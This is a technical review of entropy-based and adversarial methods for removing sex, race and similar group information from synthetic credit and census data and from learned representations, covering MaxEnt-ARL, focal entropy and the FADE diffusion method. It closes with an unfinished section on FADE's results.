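# Removing group information from generated data by maximising a classifier's uncertainty

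## Group information, proxies and entropy

Lenders train loan-scoring models on the records of past applicants, which are private, hard to share and often incomplete. One way around these problems is to use synthetic data, artificial records that a program generates to reproduce the statistical properties of real ones. *Using Synthetic Data in Financial Services*, a 2024 report from Britain's financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), describes a typical use. A lender never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid, so its repayment records cover only those it accepted. Synthetic applicants can help fill this gap.

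If a bank's past decisions disadvantaged women, a generator that copies the bank's data to create synthetic applicants will reproduce that pattern. Le Quy, Nguyen Tuan and colleagues (2026) note concerns in *FairFinGAN* that it may even amplify the pattern. Researchers have therefore built generators whose output is meant to be fair. One family of these methods tries to remove information about a person's group from the records. It trains the generator to maximise the entropy of a classifier's prediction, a measure of how uncertain that prediction is, until the classifier can no longer tell whether a record resembles a man's or a woman's.

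### Why deleting the column is not enough

The *sensitive attribute* is the group membership, such as sex or race, that the data should not reveal. Deleting its column, an approach known as fairness through unawareness, does not hide it, because other columns predict it. A *proxy* is a feature, or a combination of features, from which someone can infer the sensitive attribute. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) gives the name on a CV as an example of a single feature and a person's browsing history as an example of a combination. *Generating and Using Synthetic Data for Models in Financial Services* (FCA Synthetic Data Expert Group, 2025) lists postcode and occupation as proxies in finance.

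Some proxies are almost the same as the attribute itself. The Adult census dataset, on which much of this research relies, has a "relationship" column whose values include "husband" and "wife". *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (Sharma, 2026), a study by an employee of the lending company Upstart, tested the dataset's features one at a time and flagged "husband" as a proxy for male and "wife" as a proxy for female.

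To measure how much the remaining columns reveal, researchers train a *group classifier*, a model that predicts the sensitive attribute from a record or from the list of numbers a network has turned it into. *Leakage* is the information about the sensitive attribute that such a model can still recover after debiasing. Deleting the sensitive column is the crudest form of debiasing and can leave a lot of leakage. In *FairGAN*, Xu, Yuan and colleagues (2018) predicted sex from Adult's other columns with a simple linear classifier. Its balanced error rate, the average of the error rates for men and women, was 0.154, compared with 0.5 for random guessing. They also point out that filling the sex column with random values does not help. The table then shows no link between sex and income, but a model trained on it can still treat men and women differently when used on real applicants, because the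 proxies are intact.

The remaining data can also reveal group membership much more weakly. Navya, Sreekanth and Uma Sankari (2026), in *Structural Gender Bias in Credit Scoring*, removed gender from 30,000 Taiwanese credit records and trained models to predict it from the other data. The best model reached an AUC of 0.65. (AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other, so random guessing gives 0.5.) Age and marital status were the strongest predictors, but credit limit and recent bills also helped. The result shows that some information about gender survives deletion, and Navya and colleagues present it as proof that blindness to gender fails. However, an AUC of 0.65 would not let anyone name a particular client's gender with confidence.

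*A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning* (Le Quy, Roy and colleagues, 2021) gives the usual reason for not deleting the proxies as well, which is that removing every feature that correlates with the sensitive attribute might drastically reduce the data's usefulness for the task. Proxies can also be hard to find. In one of Sharma's simulations, a yes-or-no feature is "yes" for only 1% of records. The sensitive group makes up 20% of all records but about 92% of those marked "yes". The feature's AUC for predicting the group across the whole dataset is only 0.51, which looks harmless, even though a "yes" almost gives away a person's group. Accuracy and AUC are averages over everybody, so a low value can hide a few people whose group is still easy to predict.

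### Entropy, and the idea behind the method

A group classifier outputs a probability for each group, and the probabilities add up to 1. Entropy measures how spread out they are. Writing p₁, p₂ and so on for the probabilities, the formula is

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)

and the result is in bits. Three predictions for a dataset with two groups show how it behaves.

| Probability of "man" | Probability of "woman" | Entropy |
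|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.08 bits |
| 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.72 bits |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 bit |

In the middle row, the man's term contributes −0.8 × log₂ 0.8 = 0.26 and the woman's term −0.2 × log₂ 0.2 = 0.46. Entropy is highest when every group gets the same probability, reaching 1 bit for two groups and log₂ 5, or about 2.32 bits, for five. Papers that use natural logarithms report 0.69 where this table has 1, which is the same amount of entropy in different units.

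The entropy curve flattens near its maximum. Lowering the predicted probability from 0.99 to 0.8 adds 0.64 bits, but lowering it from 0.8 to 0.5 adds only 0.28, and a prediction of 0.6 already has an entropy of 0.97 bits. Entropy also does not depend on whether the prediction is correct. A prediction of 0.99 for "man" has an entropy of 0.08 bits whether the record describes a man or a woman, so computing it does not require knowing a synthetic applicant's sex.

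Lin, Li and colleagues (2024), in *FADE*, build a generator of synthetic records on the intuition that if a record carries no sign of its group, a classifier should be unsure which group it belongs to. They therefore change the record until the classifier is unsure. The *uniform target* is the aim of making the group classifier give every group equal probability, which is equivalent to maximising the entropy of its prediction.

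The method has two main alternatives. *Adversarial debiasing* trains a model to increase the error of a group classifier while the classifier is trained to reduce it. *Reweighting* leaves the records unchanged but gives some more weight than others, so that group and outcome are no longer associated.

### GANs and diffusion models

Most of the generators in this literature are of two types. One is the *generative adversarial network* (GAN), which consists of two neural networks trained against each other. The generator, G, turns a list of random numbers z into a fake record. The discriminator, D, receives real and fake records and outputs the probability that each is real. Training alternates between adjusting D to separate real from fake more accurately and adjusting G so that D gives its fakes a higher probability of being real. D maximises and G minimises the average of log D(x) over real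 records x plus the average of log(1 − D(G(z))) over fake ones. In theory, training converges when the fake records follow the same distribution as the real ones, and D's best output is then one half for every record. Tables are harder to generate because a column such as occupation holds one of a few fixed values, and the gradient that trains G cannot pass back through a hard choice among them. Xu and colleagues solve this by adding a decoder network that turns continuous numbers into table columns, and the *FairFinGAN* generator uses a smooth approximation to the choice.

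A *diffusion model* learns to remove noise. The forward process adds a little random noise to a real record at each of many steps until only noise is left. Step i computes xᵢ = √(1 − βᵢ) · xᵢ₋₁ + √βᵢ · u, where u is fresh Gaussian noise and βᵢ sets how much of it enters. A network trains on these noisy records to estimate, at every noise level, which direction of change would make a record more probable under the data. Generation starts from pure noise and follows these estimates step by step to a finished record. Because a diffusion model builds a record gradually, whereas a GAN produces one in a single pass, each step can include a further gradient that pushes the sample towards a wanted property. This technique is called *guidance*, and it does not require retraining the diffusion model.

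### Two fairness gaps

Whether a model trained on the data treats the groups alike is a separate question from whether the data still contains group information. Researchers usually measure equal treatment with two numbers. The *demographic parity gap* is the difference between groups in the rate of favourable predictions. The *equalised odds gap* averages the difference between groups in true-positive rate (for a lender, the approval rate among people who would repay) and the difference in false-positive rate (the approval rate among people who would default).

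| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Approved, of those who would repay | 48 of 60 (0.80) | 35 of 50 (0.70) |
| Approved, of those who would default | 12 of 40 (0.30) | 5 of 50 (0.10) |
| Approved, of all applicants | 60 of 100 (0.60) | 40 of 100 (0.40) |

The demographic parity gap is 0.60 − 0.40 = 0.20. The equalised odds gap is the average of 0.10 and 0.20, which is 0.15. A perfect model, which approved exactly the people who would repay, would have an equalised odds gap of zero but still have a demographic parity gap of 0.10, because 60 of the men and 50 of the women would repay.

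Lin and colleagues average the two differences, as here, but the 2021 survey by Le Quy and colleagues adds them, so the same lender would score 0.30 on a scale that runs to 2. Anyone comparing figures across papers has to check which definition each one uses.

Data can still reveal group membership when the models trained on them show only small gaps. In the Taiwanese study, both gaps were close to zero for all twelve of the models that Navya and colleagues trained to predict default, although gender could be partly recovered from the same data. This contrast is less striking than it sounds, because about three quarters of the clients did not default. A model could reach an accuracy of around 75% by predicting that nobody would default, and it would then have no gap. The twelve models' accuracy was 76 to 78%.

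### The Adult dataset

Several of the experiments on synthetic tables use Adult, also known as Census Income. Its records come from people who answered the US Current Population Survey in March 1994. Ronny Kohavi and Barry Becker prepared the data and donated it to a public repository at the University of California, Irvine, in 1996, according to *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022). The task is to use columns such as age, education, occupation, marital status, weekly hours and capital gains to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Many researchers drop the 3,620 of the 48,842 records that have missing values and work with the remaining 45,222, which is one reason figures for the same quantity differ slightly between papers.

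Sex is the usual sensitive attribute in Adult. The 2021 survey counts 32,650 men and 16,192 women, so the *base rate*, the share of each group in the data, is about 67% men and 33% women. A group classifier that always predicted "man" would therefore be right about two times in three, so accuracy in predicting sex on Adult should be compared with 67%, not 50%. The balanced error rate avoids this problem, since the same classifier scores 0.5 on it. About one person in four earns more than $50,000. Xu and colleagues give the difference between the sexes as 0.199, which corresponds to roughly 31% of men and 11% of women. A generator that imitated Adult perfectly would reproduce this difference.

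The dataset is old and its coding of households is dated, but it remains the default. Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021), in *Retiring Adult*, found more than 300 fairness papers that used it, and *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* (2026) still calls it arguably the most studied benchmark in machine learning. Ding and colleagues traced the records to their source in the census files and concluded that the income threshold is a particular weakness. In 1994, an income of $50,000 was at the 76th percentile for the whole population and the 89th for women. Because so few women earned more than that, a model can be right about most of them by predicting a low income. A standard logistic regression was correct for 85% of people overall and 92.7% of women.

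Ding and colleagues also rebuilt the dataset with the exact incomes and tested three standard debiasing methods at different income thresholds. Equalising the rate of favourable predictions reduced accuracy considerably more at thresholds near $25,000 than near $50,000. If a method removes bias on Adult with little loss of accuracy, the choice of threshold may be part of the reason. Ding and colleagues released Folktables, a set of larger tasks from newer census surveys, as a replacement for Adult. Sharma's study uses one of these tasks alongside Adult.

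## Where the uniform target came from: image representations, 2015 to 2025

The uniform target comes from computer vision, where researchers first used it to make a network ignore which camera had taken a picture. *Simultaneous Deep Transfer Across Domains and Tasks* (Tzeng, Hoffman and colleagues, 2015) addresses domain adaptation, the problem of making a model trained on one kind of data work on another. One of its test sets shows office objects, such as keyboards and file cabinets, in images from Amazon, a digital SLR camera and a webcam. A network called the encoder turns each input into a list of numbers, its *representation*. If the representations differ between Amazon and webcam images, a network trained on labelled Amazon images does worse on the webcam images.

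Tzeng and colleagues trained a domain classifier to tell from the representation which source an image came from. They then adjusted the encoder to minimise a quantity they named the domain confusion loss:

L = −(1/D) · (log q₁ + log q₂ + … + log q_D)

Here D is the number of domains, and q₁, q₂ and so on are the probabilities the domain classifier assigns to them. The formula is the cross-entropy between a uniform distribution and the classifier's prediction. With two domains, the cross-entropy is lowest, at 1 bit, when each gets a probability of 0.5. It rises to 1.32 bits for a prediction of 0.8 and 0.2, and to 3.33 bits for 0.99 and 0.01.

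Minimising the confusion loss and maximising entropy both lead to a uniform prediction, but their gradients differ in size. When the classifier is almost certain, entropy barely changes with the score that the classifier converts into a probability. At a prediction of 0.99, the gradient of the confusion loss with respect to that score is about eleven times as large as the gradient of entropy. An encoder trained to maximise entropy therefore gets only a weak signal from the inputs whose group is most obvious.

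The two training goals conflict, because the domain classifier can be accurate only if the representation reveals the domain. Tzeng and colleagues therefore alternated between them, updating the classifier with the encoder fixed and then the encoder with the classifier fixed. They wanted better object recognition in the new domain, and traces of the webcam left in the representation would not have harmed anyone. Hiding a person's sex or age is a stricter requirement, because someone can exploit any trace that remains.

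### The zero-sum game and gradient reversal

Adversarial debiasing gives the encoder a different goal, which is to make the group classifier wrong. Xie, Dai and colleagues (2017), in *Controllable Invariance through Adversarial Feature Learning*, train three networks together. The encoder turns an input into a representation, a predictor uses the representation for the actual task, such as predicting income, and a group classifier uses it to predict the sensitive attribute. Let q(y) be the probability that the predictor gives to the correct answer, and q(s) the probability that the group classifier gives to the true group. The game is then

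min over encoder and predictor, max over group classifier, of the average of γ · log q(s) − log q(y)

The group classifier raises q(s) and the encoder lowers it, so the two play a zero-sum game over q(s). The encoder and the predictor together raise q(y). The weight γ sets how much hiding the group counts relative to predicting y.

The usual way to train such a game is *gradient reversal*, which Yaroslav Ganin and Victor Lempitsky introduced in 2015. Networks learn from gradients passed backwards from the loss through each layer. Normally, the group classifier's gradient would flow back into the encoder and make the group easier to detect. A gradient reversal layer between the two networks leaves the representation unchanged on the forward pass but multiplies the gradient by −1 on the backward pass. A single update therefore trains the classifier to detect the group and the encoder to hide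 it. Xie and colleagues chose gradient reversal over alternating updates because earlier work had found it easier to optimise.

They also worked out the game's end point for sufficiently powerful networks. The best possible group classifier outputs the true probability of each group given the representation. Against that classifier, the encoder's goal is to maximise the entropy of the group given the representation. So the older game already had maximal uncertainty as its theoretical end point, although its training signal has no explicit entropy term.

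### MaxEnt-ARL

Roy and Boddeti (2019), in *Mitigating Information Leakage in Image Representations*, put entropy into the training signal itself. Their method, maximum entropy adversarial representation learning (MaxEnt-ARL), keeps the same three networks but gives them two separate objectives:

group classifier: minimise the average of −log q(s)

encoder and predictor: minimise the average of −log q(y) + α · (log m − H)

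H is the entropy of the group classifier's prediction, m is the number of groups and α is a weight. The term log m − H is zero when the prediction is uniform and positive otherwise. The group classifier still learns to identify the true group, but the encoder is now trained to make the classifier's prediction uniform rather than wrong, so the game is no longer zero-sum.

Roy and Boddeti illustrate the difference between the zero-sum game and MaxEnt-ARL with three groups, of which the first is the true one. Suppose the classifier outputs (0.33, 0.17, 0.5) for one input and (0.33, 0.33, 0.33) for another. The zero-sum game scores the two the same, because both give the true group 0.33. Their entropies are 1.46 and 1.58 bits, so MaxEnt-ARL keeps adjusting the first. The zero-sum game also does not stop at a uniform prediction. It pushes the true group's probability towards zero, where the classifier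 is certain of a wrong answer. With two groups, anyone can recover the true group by reversing the answers of a classifier that is reliably wrong.

This argument applies only while the group classifier is suboptimal. A reliably wrong classifier would soon learn to reverse its answers. Against the optimal classifier, the average of log q(s) equals minus the average entropy, so the encoder has the same goal in both games. Any advantage of MaxEnt-ARL has to arise during training, while the classifier lags behind the encoder.

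A more practical advantage is that the entropy term needs no group labels, so the encoder can learn from records whose group is unknown or withheld for privacy. The group classifier still needs some labelled records.

Roy and Boddeti's remaining reason is convergence, which they examine in a very small example. The encoder, group classifier and predictor each multiply their input by a single weight, w₁, w₂ and w₃ respectively. The data consist of one input, x = 1, paired with all four combinations of two yes-or-no labels, so the input predicts neither label. Both the zero-sum game and MaxEnt-ARL have a resting point where all three weights are zero. They traced training from starting points close to it. With w₃ fixed at zero, the zero-sum game circled the resting point without reaching it, while MaxEnt-ARL converged.

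This happens because the product w₁w₂ determines the group classifier's output, and a product of zero gives a probability of 0.5. Since the labels are random, the group classifier lowers its loss by shrinking the product. The encoder in the zero-sum game raises that loss by enlarging the product, whereas the encoder in MaxEnt-ARL also shrinks the product. The example suits entropy because the two groups are equally common, so the classifier's best answer is the uniform one. The result also depends on the form of the classifier, since both games converged when Roy and Boddeti replaced the multiplication with the square of the representation plus a constant.

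### How much group information was left

To measure leakage, Roy and Boddeti froze the finished encoder and trained a *fresh classifier*, a group classifier that had played no part in the debiasing. Its accuracy in three of their tests was as follows.

| Test and sensitive attribute | Original data | Zero-sum game | MaxEnt-ARL | Chance or base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian mixture, colour | – | 70% | 63% | 50% |
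| Adult, sex | 85% | 67.7% | 65.5% | about 67% |
| Yale B, direction of light | 96% | 57% | 40% | 20% |

The Gaussian mixture consists of artificial points in four clouds. Each point has a shape, which the task is to predict, and a colour, which the encoder should hide. The fresh classifier scored 13 points above chance with MaxEnt-ARL and 20 above with the zero-sum game, so both removed only part of the colour information. This classifier was a logistic regression, which can find only linear patterns, and a more flexible one might have recovered more. Complete removal is possible on data of this kind. Sadeghi, Yu and Boddeti (2019), in *On the Global Optima of Kernelized Adversarial Representation Learning*, study a simplified game whose best solution they can calculate exactly. On a similar mixture, they reduced the fresh classifier's accuracy to 50% while still separating the shapes.

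On Adult, the fresh classifier's accuracy was close to the base rate with both methods. With MaxEnt-ARL it was 65.5%, 2.2 points lower than with the zero-sum game. That is slightly worse than always guessing "man", so the difference is not evidence that MaxEnt-ARL hides gender better. Sadeghi and colleagues rate methods by their distance from the base rate, and by that measure MaxEnt-ARL (1.9 points away) does worse than the zero-sum game (0.3). Accuracy in predicting income was 84.6% for MaxEnt-ARL and 84.4% for the zero-sum game, compared with 85% on the original data.

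The zero-sum game may not hide sex on Adult. Xie and colleagues tested their representation with a logistic regression. In *Invariant Representations without Adversarial Training*, Moyer, Gao and colleagues (2018) rebuilt the method and tested it with a new three-layer network, which identified sex with 88.8% accuracy even though the group classifier trained alongside the encoder had done badly. They could not reproduce the low leakage that Xie and colleagues had reported, and they say they may have accidentally built a stronger classifier. Their study predates MaxEnt-ARL, so it gives no comparable figure for entropy, but it shows how much a leakage figure near the base rate can depend on the classifier used for testing.

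MaxEnt-ARL had its clearest success on the Extended Yale B dataset, which contains face photos of 38 people lit from five directions. The task is to recognise the person, and the encoder should hide the direction of the light. Identity and lighting are unrelated, so hiding the lighting need not make recognition less accurate. Both methods recognised 89% of the faces, but the fresh classifier identified the lighting 40% of the time after MaxEnt-ARL and 57% after the zero-sum game.

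However, Roy and Boddeti took the 57% from Xie and colleagues' paper and did not rerun the method. With only 190 training images, the choice of test classifier matters a lot. In *The Variational Fair Autoencoder*, Louizos, Swersky and colleagues (2015) tested a single representation of these faces with two classifiers. A logistic regression identified the lighting 56.5% of the time and a random forest 43.5%, a difference nearly as large as MaxEnt-ARL's lead. MaxEnt-ARL's 40% is also still twice chance. Sadeghi and colleagues' exact method reached chance, 20%, while recognising 86% of the faces.

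Roy and Boddeti's test on CIFAR-10, a set of small photos in ten classes, shows a further problem with such figures. The task is to tell living things from objects, and the sensitive attribute is the exact class, such as dog or truck. They give 10%, the rate of random guessing, as the ideal accuracy for the fresh classifier. But six of the classes are animals and four are objects, so anyone who knows which kind a photo shows can guess within that kind and be right 20% of the time on average. If a representation allows perfect accuracy on the task, a competent classifier can therefore identify the exact class at least 20% of the time.

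At 96.8% task accuracy, MaxEnt-ARL's fresh classifier scored 21.1%, which is about as low as it could go. At 92.3% it scored only 12.0%, compared with 19.7% for the zero-sum game at a similar task accuracy. This gap is weak evidence that entropy removed more information, because guessing a class within the task predictor's answer would have been right at least 18% of the time. The fresh classifier was therefore missing information that the representation contained. Its predictions were also nearly uniform, with an average entropy of about 2.27 nats (natural-log units) out of a possible 2.30, so a uniform output did not mean that the information was gone.

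### Focal entropy

Later methods kept the entropy term but changed other components. *Fairness by Learning Orthogonal Disentangled Representations* (Sarhan, Navab and colleagues, 2020) splits the representation into two parts, one used for the task and one meant to hold the sensitive information. Training maximises the group classifier's entropy on the task part, while a separation term pushes the two parts towards perpendicular directions. Sarhan and colleagues also tested the method by removing components one at a time. On most of their five datasets, the entropy and separation terms together hid noticeably more than only training the second part to predict the sensitive attribute, while either term alone did not.

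Klein and Nabi (2025), in *Learning Private Representations through Entropy-based Adversarial Training*, also split the representation and discard the sensitive part after training. Their main change is to the entropy. They argue that plain entropy is too easy to satisfy when there are many classes, because it treats all wrong answers alike. For example, suppose a classifier is given a photo of an otter from CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. If it rules out beaver, dolphin, seal and whale but spreads its probability evenly over the other 96 classes, the entropy is 6.58 bits, compared with a maximum of 6.64. The entropy is barely reduced even though the classifier can tell an otter from the animals that most resemble it, and preventing that is the hard part of hiding the class.

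*Focal entropy* concentrates the confusion on these look-alikes. For each input it divides the classes into the k most similar ones and the rest, using either the labels or a model's scores. The target distribution is uniform within each group, but a similar class gets far more probability than a dissimilar one. Klein and Nabi describe the total as split equally between the two groups. But under their formula, with k = 5 on CIFAR-100, each similar class gets 0.19, which adds up to 95%, and the other 95 classes share the remaining 5%. In training they use a simpler version that maximises entropy separately within each group.

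Klein and Nabi also blame plain entropy for shortcuts such as label swapping, in which the encoder makes one person's photos look like another's. The classifier is then wrong, but a fresh classifier can learn the new pairing, so the group information is still there. This part of their argument is less convincing, because entropy does not depend on whether a prediction is correct. Maximising it therefore gives the encoder no incentive to settle on a swap, unlike the zero-sum game. They did observe that accuracy oscillated during training with plain entropy and was much steadier with focal entropy.

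Focal entropy did better in their direct comparison of the two. On CIFAR-100, the task was to identify which of 20 broad categories a photo belongs to, with the exact class treated as sensitive. Task accuracy was 82% with focal entropy and 70% with plain entropy, while the fresh classifier found the exact class 16% of the time in both cases. Each category contains five classes, so identifying the category with 82% accuracy and then guessing among its classes would also give the exact class about 16% of the time. If the fresh classifier was competent, focal entropy had hidden nearly everything about the exact class beyond what the category reveals.

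The other comparison uses CelebA, a dataset of more than 200,000 photos of 10,177 celebrities. The encoder has to preserve attributes such as smiling and hide the person's identity. The plain-entropy and focal-entropy versions both predicted the attributes with 90% accuracy. The fresh classifier identified the right person in 6.1% of cases with plain entropy and 0.7% with focal entropy. A classifier with about twice the capacity raised the focal-entropy figure to 0.9%. Chance is about 0.01%, so some information about identity survived.

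### Conflicting figures for MaxEnt-ARL

Klein and Nabi also compare their method with earlier ones, and they report worse results for MaxEnt-ARL than Roy and Boddeti did. The larger disagreement is on German credit, a dataset of 1,000 bank clients classed as good or bad credit risks.

| German credit, MaxEnt-ARL | Credit risk | Sensitive attribute |
|---|---|---|
| Roy and Boddeti | 86.3% | 72.7% |
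| Sadeghi and colleagues | 72.5% | 80.0% |
| Klein and Nabi | 72% | 80% |

Klein and Nabi credit the figures for other methods to earlier papers, and this row matches the one in Sadeghi and colleagues. The change therefore happened in 2019, between two papers that share an author, Vishnu Boddeti. For the original data, Roy and Boddeti also give 87% for credit risk and 80% for the sensitive attribute, while Sadeghi and colleagues give the reverse. The columns must be swapped in at least one of the papers, more likely the earlier one, since no other debiasing method in either paper gets above 77% on credit risk.

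The papers disagree on which attribute is sensitive. Roy and Boddeti, like Klein and Nabi, name gender, while Sadeghi and colleagues name age. Moyer and colleagues explain that the standard preparation of these datasets, by Richard Zemel and colleagues in 2013, uses age for German credit and gender for Adult, and that some later papers mislabel Adult. *Hierarchical VampPrior Variational Fair Auto-Encoder* (2018) uses the same preparation and also names age for German credit. Louizos and colleagues had reversed the two, naming gender for German credit and age for Adult, and Xie and colleagues repeated their description.

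The mix-up matters because the base rates differ. Sadeghi and colleagues' distances from random guessing imply a base rate of 81% for age, so the 80% in their table is no better than always guessing the larger age group. A score of 72.7% would be eight points worse than that guess. Roy and Boddeti probably tested for gender and compared the result with older figures for age. A different split of the data could also explain the score, since Moyer and colleagues, who use age, report a base rate of 72.5% on theirs. Under either explanation, the German credit results are not evidence that MaxEnt-ARL hides more than the zero-sum game. Klein and Nabi's result of 70%, which they present as ten points better than MaxEnt-ARL's, has the same weakness.

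For Yale B, Klein and Nabi report a leakage of 57% for MaxEnt-ARL, but Roy and Boddeti and Sadeghi and colleagues both report 40%. The two methods directly above MaxEnt-ARL in Klein and Nabi's table also have 57%, so this is most likely a copying error. Their own method reaches 20%, which is chance level and still better than 40%. The focus on similar classes can't explain this improvement, because on Yale B, Adult and German credit, Klein and Nabi set k to the total number of classes, which turns focal entropy back into plain entropy. The improvement must come from something else in their design, such as the split representation.

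## FADE: steering a diffusion model toward samples the classifier cannot place

FADE applies the uniform target to whole synthetic records instead of representations. It uses guidance to steer a diffusion model towards records whose group a classifier cannot confidently predict. Lin and colleagues published the method in August 2025 in the proceedings of the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence. *Fair Data Generation via Score-based Diffusion Model* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier version, FADM, which differs in one important formula.

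Lin and colleagues also want a model that stays accurate and fair in a new *domain*, meaning a population absent from the training data. A model trained on one population often does worse on another, and it may treat groups less equally there.

FADE has three stages. Lin and colleagues first pre-train a diffusion model, a group classifier, and a label classifier that predicts the outcome of interest, such as income. They then use the two classifiers to guide the diffusion model while it generates records. Finally, they train an ordinary *downstream classifier* on the generated records and test it on records of real people from the new domain.

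### Pre-training across domains

On Adult, the domains are the five racial categories in the data. Each category serves in turn as the test domain, and the other four are used for training.

Pre-training rehearses the move to a new domain. In each round, three of the four training domains form a support set and the fourth forms a query set. Lin and colleagues compute the networks' loss on the support set and take a trial gradient step to reduce it. They then compute the loss of the adjusted networks on the query set. The real update minimises

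δ · (support loss before the trial step) + (1 − δ) · (query loss after the trial step)

where δ is a weight between 0 and 1. The query loss is low only if the patterns learned from three domains also hold in the fourth, so this objective favours patterns that carry over. All three networks go through the procedure, which is a form of meta-learning. Lin and colleagues then freeze them, and none of them changes during generation.

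### Classifier guidance

The generation stage builds on *classifier guidance*. Dhariwal and Nichol (2021), in *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis*, used it to make a diffusion model produce images of a chosen class, such as corgis. By Bayes' rule, the probability of an image x given a class y satisfies

log p(x | y) = log p(x) + log p(y | x) − log p(y)

The last term does not depend on the image, so its gradient is zero. The diffusion model already estimates the gradient of log p(x), which makes the image more realistic. A classifier supplies the gradient of log p(y | x), which makes the image look more like the class. The sampler adds the two gradients at every step.

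When Dhariwal and Nichol used the classifier's gradient unscaled, the classifier gave the finished images a probability of around 50% for the desired class, but the images did not look like that class. They solved this by multiplying the gradient of log p(y | x) by a constant s greater than 1. The result is the gradient of log p(y | x)ˢ, which corresponds to a sharper version of the classifier's probability. Scaling up the gradient also makes the images less varied. At a scale of 10, recall, a measure of diversity, fell from 0.63 to 0.44.

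### Deriving the entropy term

In FADE, the condition is not a class but a signal a, which stands for the strength of "fair control". Let H(x) be the entropy of the group classifier's prediction for a record x. Lin and colleagues' equation 11 defines the probability of the signal as

p(a = λ | x) = λ · H(x) / C

where C is a normalisation constant. The logarithm is log λ + log H(x) − log C. Only the middle term depends on the record, so the gradient is ∇ log H(x), and λ has dropped out. Yet their equation 12 uses λ · ∇ log H(x), with λ as the strength of the guidance. The derivation does not produce this factor, so Lin and colleagues have in effect put it back by hand. They also declare that the signal lies between 0 and 1, but they test values of λ from 0.1 to 100.

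The sampling rule is sound, but equation 11 needs a small change to justify it. If the probability is proportional to H(x)^λ, its logarithm is λ · log H(x) plus a constant, and the gradient is the one in equation 12. Dhariwal and Nichol use a power s in the same way.

The corrected formula also gives λ a concrete meaning. For two groups, entropy in bits lies between 0 and 1, so H(x)^λ can serve as a probability. If someone drew records from the unguided diffusion model and kept each one with probability H(x)^λ, the kept records would follow the distribution that guidance tries to approximate.

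| Probability of "man" | Kept at λ = 1 | Kept at λ = 10 | Kept at λ = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 8% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 0.80 | 72% | 4% | under 0.1% |
| 0.60 | 97% | 74% | 5% |
| 0.50 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

At λ = 1, the output would still include most records that the classifier assigns to a group with 80% confidence. Only a large λ restricts the output to records for which the classifier's predictions are close to uniform, which may explain why Lin and colleagues test values far above 1.

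### Why the logarithm matters

With two groups, the classifier computes a score s and turns it into a probability q = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ) for one of them, say men. A score of zero gives q = 0.5, the boundary between the groups. With natural logarithms, the entropy is

H = −q · ln q − (1 − q) · ln(1 − q)

Its derivative with respect to q is ln((1 − q)/q), which equals −s. The derivative of q with respect to s is q(1 − q). Multiplying the two gives the derivative of H with respect to the score, and dividing by H gives the derivative of log H:

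plain H: −s · q(1 − q)

log H: −s · q(1 − q) / H

The minus sign means that the push moves the score towards zero from either side. The table gives its size.

| Score s | Probability q | Push from plain H | Push from log H |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.20 | 0.34 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.14 | 0.71 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.03 | 0.83 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 0.0005 | 0.91 |

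Both pushes vanish at the boundary, but they differ greatly far from it. When the classifier is almost certain, the entropy curve is nearly flat, so plain H hardly moves the record. The entropy is also close to zero there, so dividing the gradient by it gives a push of ordinary size. For large s, H is approximately (s + 1)e⁻ˢ and the size of its gradient is approximately s · e⁻ˢ, so their ratio is approximately s/(s + 1), which is close to 1.

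FADM took the probability of the fairness signal to be proportional to e^H, whose logarithm is H. A record that was obviously a man's would therefore have received almost no push, the same weakness entropy has as a training signal for encoders. The published version of FADE fixes this, although Lin and colleagues do not compare the two formulas in an experiment.

These figures describe the push on the classifier's score. The sampler multiplies them by the gradient of the score with respect to the record's features to get the push on the record. If the score barely responds to small changes in a feature, guidance will barely change that feature under either formula.

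### Choosing the label first

Each synthetic record also needs a label, such as high or low income, because the downstream classifier learns from labelled examples. Earlier generators treated the label as another column and generated it with the features. Lin and colleagues argue that this does not combine well with entropy guidance, because pushing records away from recognisable groups would also alter their labels. A record with a high earner's features could end up labelled as low income.

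FADE therefore fixes the label y before generation starts and uses the label classifier to steer the features towards it. The full direction of each step is

∇ log p(x) + λ · ∇ log H(x) + λ_y · ∇ log p(y | x)

The first term makes the record realistic, the second makes its group harder to identify, and the third makes it fit the chosen label. Choosing the label also lets the user generate equal numbers of high and low earners, although only about a quarter of the people in Adult are high earners.

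The second and third terms can work against each other because some features that predict a high income also reveal sex. "Husband" is a likely example. The label classifier's gradient may introduce such a feature while the entropy gradient removes it, and the outcome then depends on the two terms' weights.

### Guidance on noisy records

The records are still partly noise during most of the sampling, so the classifiers have to work on noisy input. Dhariwal and Nichol trained their classifier on noisy images and gave it the noise level as an input. In *Diffusion Classifier Guidance for Non-robust Classifiers*, Vaeth, Kumar and colleagues (2025) trained one classifier to recognise the attribute "female" in clean celebrity photos and another to recognise it in photos with noise added, then tested both at increasing noise levels. The accuracy of the classifier trained on clean photos fell to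 chance within the first quarter of the 400 noise steps. Its gradients also changed erratically from one step to the next, so they gave the sampler little useful direction.

One remedy is to subtract the noise that the diffusion model detects at each step and classify the resulting estimate of the finished image. Vaeth and colleagues found that this restored much of the accuracy but left the gradients less stable than the noise-trained classifier's. Averaging the gradients over many steps made them nearly as stable, especially at lower noise.

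*CLOAK* (2025), a diffusion method for hiding private attributes in users' data, also classifies the denoised estimate so that its classifier can train on clean data. Its guidance lowers the probability of the user's actual class. With two classes, it keeps lowering that probability even below 0.5, so it resembles the zero-sum game more than the uniform target.

FADE's equations apply the group classifier directly to the noisy record. However, Lin and colleagues define the classifier without the noise level as an input, and they describe its training as ordinary classification of the source data. They may have added noise during training without mentioning it. If they did not, the entropy term probably had little useful effect until late in the sampling, when little noise remained.

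### Results on Adult and Bank

Lin and colleagues tested FADE on three datasets. The first is Adult, where sex is the sensitive attribute. The second is Bank, which comes from a bank's telemarketing campaigns and where the domains are five levels of education. The third covers police stops in New York City.

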